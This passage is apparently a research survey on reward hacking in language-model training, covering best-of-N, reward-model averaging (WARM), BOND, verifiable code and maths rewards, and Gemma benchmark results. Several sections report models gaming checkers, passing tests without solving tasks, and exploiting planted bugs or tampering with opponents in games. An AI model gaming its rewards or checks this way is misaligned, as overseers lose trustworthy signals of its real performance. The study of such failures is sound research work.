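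| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The reward model mattered far more than the method. With the weakest reward model, thousands of extra samples made the answers worse than a single attempt. With the two strongest, plain best-of-N did as well as the pessimistic method, even with that many samples.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports a steeper fall with the same weak reward model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its remedy, called caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. Large prediction errors indicate an unusual response, and caution subtracts them from the score. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

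| Test | Reward alone, best N | Reward alone, N = 512 | Reward with caution, N = 512 | Caution alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Caution helped on all three tests, although Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on GSM8K. The last column suggests that this reward model was easy to improve on, since ignoring it and choosing the most typical response beat choosing the highest-scoring one on every test. The drop from 17.3% to 1.7% therefore shows how bad over-optimisation can get, and a developer with a stronger reward model should expect a smaller drop.

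Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that the 2025 analysis uses squared error, which would change if every score were multiplied by ten, even though best-of-N would still pick the same response. They instead count how often the reward model ranks a pair of typical responses wrongly, and they judge the result by its win rate. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is about as good as any method with the same access to samples and scores. This analysis suits BOND better, because BOND doesn't use the size of the scores either.

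It still predicts reward hacking at large N. The possible loss grows at least in proportion to N times the share of misranked pairs, so an error rate of 1% could become serious well before N reaches 100. This is a worst case, and the WARM experiments did better. Their reward models misranked about 24% of new pairs, yet the summaries they chose kept improving up to N = 1,000. All three papers share an author, Block, so they are not independent, but Gao and colleagues had already measured the same rise and fall.

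As a remedy, Sriraman and Block propose picking at random from the top-scoring fraction of samples instead of always taking the winner. With 1,000 samples and a fraction of one in 20, the method picks from the top 50. At that fraction, no response becomes more than about 20 times as likely as it was under the original model, however many samples the developer draws. Soft best-of-N, one of several variants that Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) describe in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, also picks at random but favours higher scores. Wang and colleagues tune the balance between the reward model and the original language model on a small set of questions with known answers.

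Ordinary BOND has a similar limit because its target never goes beyond the chosen N, but J-BOND removes that limit. Sessa and colleagues consider this an advantage because developers don't have to choose N in advance. However, the effective N can keep growing as long as training continues. The extra KL penalty only slows this growth, because the anchor moves too.

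## What do test-based and answer-checked rewards change?

Google DeepMind's researchers built WARM, WARP and BOND for use with a learned reward model. For Gemma 3, the team added two rewards that don't need one. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists them as feedback from running code and "ground-truth rewards" for maths problems. Both are verifiable rewards, meaning that a program checks the response. The team doesn't describe its checks, so the papers it cites are the best guide to how they work.

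### Rewards from running code

For code, the team cites Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, who trained Meta's Llama models on problems from programming competitions. One training episode works as follows:

1. The model reads a problem and writes a program.
2. The system runs the program on a few public tests. If any test fails, the system adds the results and error messages to the conversation, and the model writes a new version.
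3. The attempts end when a program passes every public test, or after the third try.
4. The system runs the last program on private tests, which the model never sees. The reward is 1 if the program passes all the public and private tests, and −1 if it fails any. An attempt without valid code costs 0.2 points.

The private tests prevent an easy form of cheating. The feedback shows the model what output each public test expects, so its next program could just print those outputs. That program would pass the public tests but fail the private ones.

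With three attempts per problem, training raised the share of test problems solved from 27.5% to 40.1% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 10.5% to 16.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model. But when the smaller model made three separate attempts without feedback, training lowered its score from 11.8% to 9.7%. It had evidently learned to use test results more than to write better first attempts. With 100 programs per problem, the larger model gained only about four points, which Gehring and colleagues take as a sign that reinforcement learning makes a model's attempts less varied.

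### Rewards from checked answers

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an open post-training recipe, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The method keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a short function. For school maths problems, the function compares the last number in the response with the known answer and gives 10 points for a match and 0 otherwise. In the final training runs, which also covered harder maths and checkable instructions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model's score stayed at 93.5%.

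DeepSeek (2025) applied the idea on a much larger scale to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, so that a rule could find and check it. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The algorithm, GRPO, samples 16 responses to each question. It scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct response scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every response scores zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

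For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek used rules to score answers where it could, and avoided learned reward models because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. WARM instead makes the learned reward model more reliable. Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the answer check, but the check alone gave better GSM8K results, and the combination made average scores across other tests noisier.

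### Why WARM has nothing to average

WARM averages the weights of several trained reward models, so it can't be applied to an answer checker, which has no trained weights. A checker also lacks the random errors that averaging reduces, since the same program normally returns the same verdict for the same response. In the error formula for averaged models, its variance is zero and all its error is bias. A developer can still combine the verdicts of several different checkers, but that is a prediction ensemble rather than weight averaging.

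WARP merges the weights of policies, so it can be used whatever reward they were trained on. However, merging is unlikely to remove an exploit that all the policies have learned.

BOND also still applies, but pass-or-fail rewards produce many ties. The published J-BOND algorithm penalises the policy's response only when it scores below both of the anchor's responses, so a wrong answer is penalised only if both anchor responses are right. On a problem that the anchor solves 10% of the time, both are right 1% of the time. Both are wrong 81% of the time, and the algorithm then has no good response to imitate. Google's "improved" BOND may handle ties differently. Adding a reward model's score would break them, but on hard problems this would often mean choosing the more appealing of two wrong answers.

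### Two kinds of checking error

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty checks. Rule-based maths checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, for example by treating "1/2" and "0.5" as different. They recognise 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, and at least 99% of the answers they accept are right. Code tests more often accept wrong programs. One audit sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. For 28.5% of those tasks, an automated attacker found a wrong solution that passed the tests.

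Random errors do surprisingly little damage. Let a be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong response and b the chance that it rejects a right one. Then

average reward = a + (1 − a − b) · c

where c is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, right responses earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.7, so the model learns more slowly but still in the right direction. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards.

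The formula assumes that errors don't depend on what the response contains. If they do, the policy can learn to trigger them. In another experiment in the survey, the checker also accepted any response containing a particular word. The model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

### Passing the tests without solving the task

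Researchers disagree about whether training makes models exploit ordinary, accidental flaws in the reward. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 short Python tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a stricter set of about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, and each version ran five times for 400 steps.

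The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that the weak tests accepted and the strict ones rejected, and judged about 48% to be wrong. The other rejections came from problems with the strict tests or unclear tasks. Yet on new tasks, the model trained with weak tests scored only 0.2 points lower, and its rate of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training. Before this training, the model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. Results were broadly similar for two other small models.

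*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in logic puzzles. The model must state a rule that explains the labels on a set of examples. A weak checker only tests whether the response labels each example correctly, so a model can pass by listing the labels without finding a rule. A stricter checker renames the objects, so a real rule still works but a list does not.

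Helff and colleagues trained two identical models, one with each checker. A gap between the two scores opened midway through training with the weak checker and kept widening, but it stayed near zero with the strict one. This shows that the checker caused the gap, though only for one kind of puzzle. Among finished models, GPT-5-mini used 0, 32 and 84 such shortcuts at low, medium and high reasoning effort, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 used none.

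Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer an explanation for such disagreements. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. At the start, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training cut this share to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for every problem, the share averaged 16% after training but varied widely between runs. At three times the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

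Li and colleagues hypothesize that the difference arises because the model uses the same weights for every problem. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem therefore makes the model more likely to give it on others. If the checker rejects the answer there, training makes it less likely again. If the checker accepts it, training makes it even more likely. Both results fit this hypothesis, since Zhang's weak tests accepted different wrong programs on different tasks, while listing labels worked on every logic puzzle. However, Li and colleagues' network has only about 100,000 parameters.

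If they are right, averaging policies may help least where reward hacking is worst. If an exploit works on nearly every problem, every training run is likely to learn it, so it would probably remain in the averaged policy.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer check can be accurate and still reward bad reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on final answers. In some solutions, the model tested a few cases and then stated a general rule. Others contained errors that happened to cancel out. The paper also describes "miracle steps", where the derivation breaks down and the correct result suddenly appears.

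Memorised answers probably explain many of these jumps. When the model had to answer without reasoning first, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of faulty reasoning.

Stronger models also sometimes reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems on which all of the small model's correct answers had relied on such reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right answer through faulty reasoning in 8 of 27 cases, and GPT-5 in 4 of 29. Rates should be lower on ordinary problems, because the selection favoured problems where such errors are likely.

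Their remedy is a reward model that scores the whole solution against criteria written for that problem. Training with it reduced miracle steps by 71%. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a similar remedy for checkable instructions, in which developers add a learned preference model or a language-model judge. This requires extra memory and computation.

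These remedies bring back a learned judge, which a policy can also exploit. The developer could also use WARM again by training several copies of the judge from the same starting point and averaging their weights.

### Gemini and Gemma with planted exploits

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured how often finished models cheat when they have the chance. They added a simulated file system to 21 text games and planted exploits in it, so that software could detect when a model used one without a human or AI judge. Single-player games had a hidden solution or a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, a model could read its opponent's instructions or tamper with what the opponent saw.

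Each of 12 models played five sequences of three games in each environment, with memory of the earlier games in the sequence. The table shows the percentage of sequences in which a model used an exploit at least once.

| Model | Hidden solution | Bug in the code | Reading instructions | Tampering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 20.2 |
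| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 | 28.5 |
| Average of all 12 | 12.7 | 34.8 | 17.5 | 3.8 | 17.2 |

Gemma's average hacking rate is about half the overall average, and all its hacking exploited bugs in the code. Only five games had such bugs, so 36% is about 9 of 25 sequences. Gemma also had the lowest rate of honest wins of any model, averaging 39.6%, so its low hacking rate may partly reflect less skill at finding exploits.

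In separate tests of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro but not Gemma, the models generally hacked more in harder games. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Roth and colleagues did not compare models with and without training on verifiable rewards, so their results can't show whether such training caused the hacking.

### What the Gemma reports leave out

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* doesn't disclose how the team weighted the different rewards. That weighting helps determine whether a policy gains more from solving the task or from raising its reward-model score. Suppose a reward model scores a broken but well-presented program 3 points above a working one. If passing the tests adds 10 points, as a correct answer does in Tülu 3, the working program still wins by 7, but if passing adds only 1 point, the broken program wins by 2.

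DeepSeek reported that it added the rule-based and learned rewards together in the final stage of training DeepSeek-R1. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

The Gemma 3 team also doesn't say whether it kept some tests private, how its maths checker compared answers, or whether it measured hacking of the tests or the checker. It could have measured hacking by scoring the training responses on a second, stricter set of tests, as Zhang did. Gemma 3's higher maths scores don't show whether hacking occurred, because a benchmark that checks only final answers also gives credit for faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

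*Gemma 4 Technical Report* adds no details about the rewards and doesn't measure test hacking. These omissions matter more for Gemma 4 because it has a thinking mode. GPT-5-mini took more shortcuts when it reasoned for longer, and a model rewarded only for its final answer can earn that reward with unsound reasoning.

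## Does averaging reward models hold up in outside tests?

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer that a program can check, so Gemma's training still depends partly on learned reward models. Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on one summarisation task, using an AI judge. Other researchers have since compared WARM with newer methods. An earlier Google project tested the idea behind WARM, that combining several reward models cancels their errors.

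### Reward models that share pre-training

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied prediction ensembles, not averaged weights. They worked at Google, but none co-wrote the WARM paper. They pre-trained T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data, producing 25 reward models of each size for each task.

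On familiar comparisons, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The 3-billion-parameter ones ranked 71.4% of pairs of Reddit summaries correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two such models each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they picked the same one only 57% of the time if they shared their pre-training and 40% of the time if they didn't.

Shared pre-training also hid errors. When one of these models chose the best of 64 summaries, its choices averaged 2.88 by its own scoring, 2.63 when scored by models with the same pre-training, and 2.35 when scored by models with different pre-training. If the last figure is closest to the truth, the first model overrated its choices by 0.53 points, and scores from models with the same pre-training showed less than half of that excess. At the two smaller model sizes, they showed less than a third. The real excess was probably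 larger, because all the models had learned from the same preference data.

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models and averaged the models' scores. They used a larger T5 reward model to evaluate the results. In best-of-64 sampling with 3-billion-parameter reward models, the summary chosen using a single reward model beat one from the SFT model 85.3% of the time. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pre-training, and to 90.0% when their pre-training differed.

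Reinforcement learning put more pressure on the reward models. These are the larger model's average scores for policies trained on Reddit summaries with the weakest KL penalty:

| Parameters in each reward model | One reward model | Ensemble with shared pre-training | Ensemble with different pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
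| 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

At the largest size, ensembles whose members shared pre-training did almost as well as those whose members didn't, which is encouraging for WARM. At the smallest size, no ensemble prevented over-optimisation. A policy trained on one small reward model with a KL penalty ten times as strong scored −0.40, better than any policy in the first row. The larger T5 model may also have scored the policies too high, because it was trained on the same preference data. When Eisenstein and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 as the judge instead, they found more reward hacking.

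Eisenstein and colleagues also found exploits that worked on every reward model in an ensemble. A policy trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of responses in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the reward was for factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter news summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. They suggest that the policy ends up writing text very different from what the labellers compared, and that the reward models all err in the same direction when they extrapolate to it.

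Different pre-training gives reward models the most useful variety, but WARM can't use it because weight averaging needs models that share their pre-training. WARM's runs differ in more than the random seed, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not test those other differences.

A developer could combine the two approaches by averaging the weights of reward models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, then averaging the scores of the merged models. With two pre-trained models and five fine-tuning runs for each, the developer would run two reward models instead of ten. None of the experiments described here tested this hybrid.

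### A later peak or a higher one

Delaying reward hacking doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and combined their scores in three ways. They used each combination to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy, then had GPT-4o-mini compare each policy's answers with GPT-4o's.

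| Reward | Training step with the best win rate | Best win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 640 | 49.1 |
| Mean of five | 896 | 47.0 |
| Lowest of five | 896 | 50.3 |
| Mean of five, minus a penalty for disagreement | 896 | 47.8 |
| PURM, the team's own method | 960 | 54.7 |

The ensembles delayed the peak by 40% but hardly changed its height. PURM uses one reward model to predict a range of plausible scores for each response, and lowers the reward when that range overlaps heavily with the ranges for other responses.

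The experiment also casts doubt on one advantage of prediction ensembles over WARM, detecting uncertainty from disagreement. Sun and colleagues swapped different shares of the training labels, and the ensemble's disagreement did not track how inconsistent the labels had become. Disagreement was also about the same for ordinary chat as for unfamiliar material such as legal questions and Japanese text. WARM's lack of this signal may therefore matter less than it seems.

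### WARM against newer methods

Two 2025 papers propose other methods and use WARM as a baseline. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues propose PAR, which limits how large the reward can get. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues propose EPPO, which penalises a change they observed inside policies that hack their reward.

| | Fu and colleagues | Miao and colleagues |
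|---|---|---|
| Models averaged in WARM | Five | Six |
| Against one reward model | WARM won by a wide margin | WARM did better, by indirect comparison |
| Against newer methods | Lost to PAR and to a simple rescaling | Lost to EPPO in all four tests |
| Fairness to WARM | Same weak KL penalty for every method, and no reported search for WARM's best settings | Apparently no KL penalty with WARM, though Ramé and colleagues had found one necessary |

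#### Limiting the size of the reward

Fu and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 base model with PPO. For WARM, they averaged five reward models trained with different seeds and slightly different learning rates. PAR needs only one reward model. It subtracts the score of a reference response from the score of the policy's response, then applies the sigmoid function. A response that scores 2 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.88, and one that scores 10 points above it gets almost 1, so the policy gains little by pushing the score higher once a response is clearly better than the reference.

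DeepSeek-V3 judged the policies after one pass through the training data. The win rates are against the SFT model and adjust for length.

| Model or reward | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50.0 | 4.56 | 899 |
| One reward model | 0.1 | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| WARM | 60.7 | 4.73 | 1,073 |
| One reward model, rescaled between its lowest and highest scores | 67.0 | 4.88 | 1,159 |
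| PAR | 70.8 | 5.06 | 1,207 |

This is the clearest outside evidence that WARM can prevent a collapse. But the gap between 0.1% and 60.7% overstates WARM's value, because the policy trained on a single reward model had already collapsed before the test. A developer who checked progress during training would have kept an earlier version. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that even PAR has only a limited effect on the best version from a run.

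Some of the collapse may have come from PPO itself. PPO trains a second model, called a critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards made the critic unstable. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. WARM may therefore also help less with a more stable algorithm.

PAR's rescaled reward beat WARM while using one reward model instead of five. That result may not apply to Gemma, because the published J-BOND algorithm already limits its reward to two values before subtracting the KL penalty. If Google's improved version does the same, Gemma's training already has much of PAR's protection, and WARM would add a different kind.

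#### Penalising changes inside the policy

EPPO is based on energy loss, which is the total size of the signals entering a language model's last layer minus the total size of those leaving it. Miao and colleagues found that energy loss rose during reinforcement learning, and rose most for responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking. EPPO lowers the reward when the policy's energy loss differs from the SFT model's.

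They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with GPT-4 as the judge. The figures below are each rival method's win rate against EPPO, converted from their results by counting a tie as half a win. A method as good as EPPO would score 50%.

| Rival | Helpfulness (%) | Harmlessness (%) | AlpacaFarm instructions (%) | Reddit summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, no KL penalty | 15.5 | 16.0 | 22.0 | 23.5 |
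| One reward model with a KL penalty | 26.0 | 37.5 | 34.5 | 30.5 |
| Prediction ensemble, mean score | 22.5 | 22.5 | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| WARM | 27.5 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 40.0 |
| InfoRM, a newer reward model | 40.5 | 36.0 | 43.0 | 43.5 |

In every test, WARM did better than both the plain ensemble and the single reward model without a KL penalty. Against a single reward model with the penalty, it did better in two tests and worse in two. A developer who can use only one of the two methods might therefore do as well with the penalty, which doesn't require training extra reward models. These comparisons are indirect because each method was scored against EPPO, and the methods might rank differently if tested against each other.

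EPPO changes how the policy is trained without changing the reward model, so a developer could combine it with WARM. Miao and colleagues combined EPPO with InfoRM, and when each was compared against InfoRM alone, the combination did better than EPPO by itself.

InfoRM was ahead of WARM in all four tests, but the paper reporting them has the same first author as the InfoRM paper, who would know best how to tune InfoRM. InfoRM compresses each response into a small internal representation before scoring it (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*). Training keeps the information that predicts labellers' preferences and discards as much of the rest as possible. InfoRM tries to remove irrelevant features within one model, whereas WARM depends on those features differing between runs.

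### A bias in the preference data

Irrelevant features are harder to discard when they predict the labels. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested RLHF on a model whose better responses also tended to contain an unwanted bias, so labels given for quality also favoured the bias.

They compared WARM with InfoRM and with RRM, which adds rearranged training comparisons to help the reward model separate relevant features from accidental ones. The win rates are measured against the policy before reinforcement learning.

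| Reward model | Highest share of biased responses (%) | Win rate reached (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 100 | Over 90 |
| RRM | 67 | 70 |
| InfoRM | 59 | 64 |

The bias grew fastest under WARM. But a standard reward model also led to 100% biased responses, so the experiment doesn't show that averaging made the problem worse. WARM's policy also improved far more according to the judge. The likely explanation is that WARM learned the labels well, including their bias, while the other two methods were less affected by the bias partly because they learned less about quality.

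In best-of-N sampling with up to 16 responses, all three reward models gave nearly the same results, and the share of biased responses rose with N. Four reward models from other developers did not reward the bias itself, but the share rose with them too because the biased responses were better. When Hahm and colleagues removed the link between bias and quality, the share stopped rising. They had built that link deliberately, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces it.

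Two theoretical papers describe the same limit for prediction ensembles. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models are unbiased, adding more of them brings the trained policy closer to the one the true reward would produce. If they share a bias, the policy instead converges to the one their biased average would produce.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that disagreement between evaluators reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose an answer deserves 2 points, but five reward models overrate its list format and give it 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2. Their average is one point too high, but their standard deviation is only 0.14, so a penalty for disagreement would barely lower the reward. The same limit should apply to WARM, since averaged weights behave much like an ensemble when the models are close together.

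### Values inherited from pre-training

Even with clean preference data, reward models can share a bias from pre-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* tested ten leading reward models by having them score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

Reward models built on Gemma gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those built on Llama gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills". On average, five of the ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma group were about relationships and none were about achievement. For the Llama group, an average of 3.67 were about relationships and 2.33 were about achievement.

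The researchers also trained reward models from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 preferences or more to bring them close together, and that didn't close the gap between either of them and a reward model built on Qwen. Two reward models from another team, trained with a method that preserves more of the original language model, still differed after more than 630,000 preferences.

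Larger models may not solve this, because the difference between "love" and "freedom" in the underlying language models generally grew with size, up to 27 billion parameters for Gemma and 70 billion for Llama.

The study did not test weight averaging, but the runs in WARM share their pre-training, so averaging them should preserve the values they got from it. More preference data reduced the gap, but repeating the fine-tuning on the same data adds no new information about what people value.

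An inherited preference is not always a mistake. People disagree about whether love or freedom matters more, and the study measured how models differ from each other, not how far they are from a correct answer. One-word answers are also weak evidence of how a policy would use such a preference in a long response. Google has not disclosed which pre-trained model it used for Gemma 3's reward models, so outsiders can't tell whether those reward models have the same leaning as the open ones built on Gemma.

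### The case for WARM

WARM's defenders can reply that some of these tests go beyond what it was designed to do. Ramé and colleagues proposed it to cope with policy drift and inconsistent labels, not with errors that all the runs share. Fu and colleagues tested resistance to drift by training for a long time, and WARM did well. Developers can address a consistent bias in the data separately, by changing how they collect comparisons.

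This reply is only partly convincing. Some of the cues that make labels inconsistent, such as length and bullet points, are also features that policies exploited in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, even with reward models from five separate pre-training runs. A labeling habit that affects only some labels makes them inconsistent, but every reward model can still learn it.

A better argument for WARM is that it takes no more compute during reinforcement learning than a single reward model. Training several reward models beforehand does take extra compute, but a developer who already does this to find the best settings can average them with almost no further compute.

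WARM isn't more efficient than PAR or a KL penalty, since both also work with one reward model. But a developer can combine these methods. PAR changes the score after the reward model produces it, and Fu and colleagues note that it can work alongside defences in the reward model itself, which would include WARM.

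## What do the released models reveal about the recipe?

The outside tests of WARM reproduced one part of Google's recipe on a small scale. Only the released Gemma models come from the whole recipe, and anyone can download and test them. But without post-training ablations, a model's scores and behavior are only weak evidence of which part of the recipe produced them.

### The same model before and after post-training

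The cleanest comparison is between the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. *Gemma 2* reports scores for both on MMLU (knowledge) and MBPP (coding).

| Gemma 2 model | MMLU, pre-trained | MMLU, instruction-tuned | MBPP, pre-trained | MBPP, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 52.2 | 56.1 | 30.2 | 36.6 |
| 9B | 71.3 | 72.3 | 52.4 | 59.2 |
| 27B | 75.2 | 76.2 | 62.6 | 67.4 |

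Post-training raised knowledge scores by only one point for the two larger models, and coding scores by between five and seven points for all three. The team suspects that instruction-tuned models are better at understanding formatted questions. If so, part of the gain comes from following the test's layout rather than from new skill.

### From Gemma 2 to Gemma 3

The changes between generations are much larger. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* compares the instruction-tuned models:

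| Benchmark | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 55.6 | 89.0 | 75.6 |
| HiddenMath (unpublished maths problems) | 14.8 | 60.3 | 43.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 20.4 | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 34.3 | 42.4 | 30.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 56.9 | 67.5 | 43.6 |
| FACTS Grounding (answers based on a supplied document) | 62.4 | 74.9 | 70.1 |
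| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 9.2 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

The gain in mathematics is probably real. Gemma 3 could have seen some MATH problems during training, but its score also quadrupled on HiddenMath, whose problems Google keeps private. Size doesn't explain the gain either, since the 4B model beat the older 27B model by 28 points on HiddenMath, though it answered fewer than half as many SimpleQA questions correctly.

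The answer-checked rewards that Google added for Gemma 3 may not fully explain its gain in maths. The team also added rewards for code that passes tests, but LiveCodeBench rose by only 9 points. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro rose by 8 and 11 points, although the team lists no answer-checked reward for science or general knowledge. Either the code reward achieved much less than the maths reward, or much of the maths gain came from something else.

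The higher score could also have other causes. Gemma 3's instruction-tuned teacher may have been especially strong at mathematics, and the changes to pre-training, including the use of a teacher for the 27B model, may have helped. The published results don't separate these causes.

### Gemma 4 and its thinking mode

*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) shows another large jump. E2B, the smallest Gemma 4 model, has an effective size of 2.3 billion parameters.

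| Benchmark | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 20.8 | 89.2 | 37.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 29.1 | 80.0 | 44.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 | 84.3 | 43.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.6 | 85.2 | 60.0 |
| IFBench (following checkable instructions) | 32.0 | 76.0 | 38.0 |
| Tau2 retail (customer service with software tools) | 6.6 | 86.4 | 34.6 |

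The smallest model repeats the earlier pattern. It beats Gemma 3 27B in mathematics and coding, but not on the knowledge questions of MMLU-Pro.

The Gemma 4 models used their thinking mode in these tests, and Gemma 3 doesn't have one. The scores therefore combine the effects of better training and more computation per answer. Thinking can't account for all the progress, because Gemma 4 also improved on long documents with the mode off. On RULER, which tests whether a model can use information spread through a long text, accuracy at 128,000 tokens rose from 66.0% to 96.4%. But that skill depends heavily on architecture and pre-training, so the gain is weak evidence about post-training.

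A more useful test would be to run Gemma 4 on AIME and LiveCodeBench with thinking switched off, which outsiders can do because a marker in the prompt controls the mode. This would show how much the written reasoning contributes, but not whether Gemma learned to reason from its teacher or from reinforcement learning.

### What the Arena ratings measure

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people enter a prompt and vote between two anonymous responses. The site converts the votes into ratings using the Bradley–Terry model, so only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, as with reward-model scores. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their comparisons, not counting ties.

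In a table from March 2025, Gemma 3 27B had a preliminary rating of 1338 and Gemma 2 27B had a rating of 1220. The 118-point gap corresponds to a win rate of about 66% for Gemma 3. In a table from 19 June 2026, Gemma 4 31B had a rating of 1451 and Gemma 3 27B had 1366. That 85-point gap corresponds to a win rate of about 62% for Gemma 4.

Ratings from different dates can't be compared directly. Gemma 3's rating rose by 28 points between the two tables, although the model hadn't changed. Subtracting its old rating from Gemma 4's would give a gap of 113 points, a third too large. Both the opponents and the questions change over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

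That shift probably helped Gemma 3. Gemma 2's post-training data was entirely in English, while the Gemma 3 team used rewards for multilingual ability, so part of the 118-point gap may come from better answers in other languages rather than a better reinforcement learning method.

The ratings also don't match the benchmark results. In March 2025, Gemma 3 27B was rated 36 points above Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. But in *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Gemini 1.5 Pro scores higher on seven of ten benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond (59.1 against 42.4), and Gemma leads only on the two maths tests. The two tables may refer to different versions of Gemini, but the contrast suggests that voters value qualities the benchmarks don't measure. These could be clear explanations and a helpful tone, or length and formatting that make an answer look better than it is.

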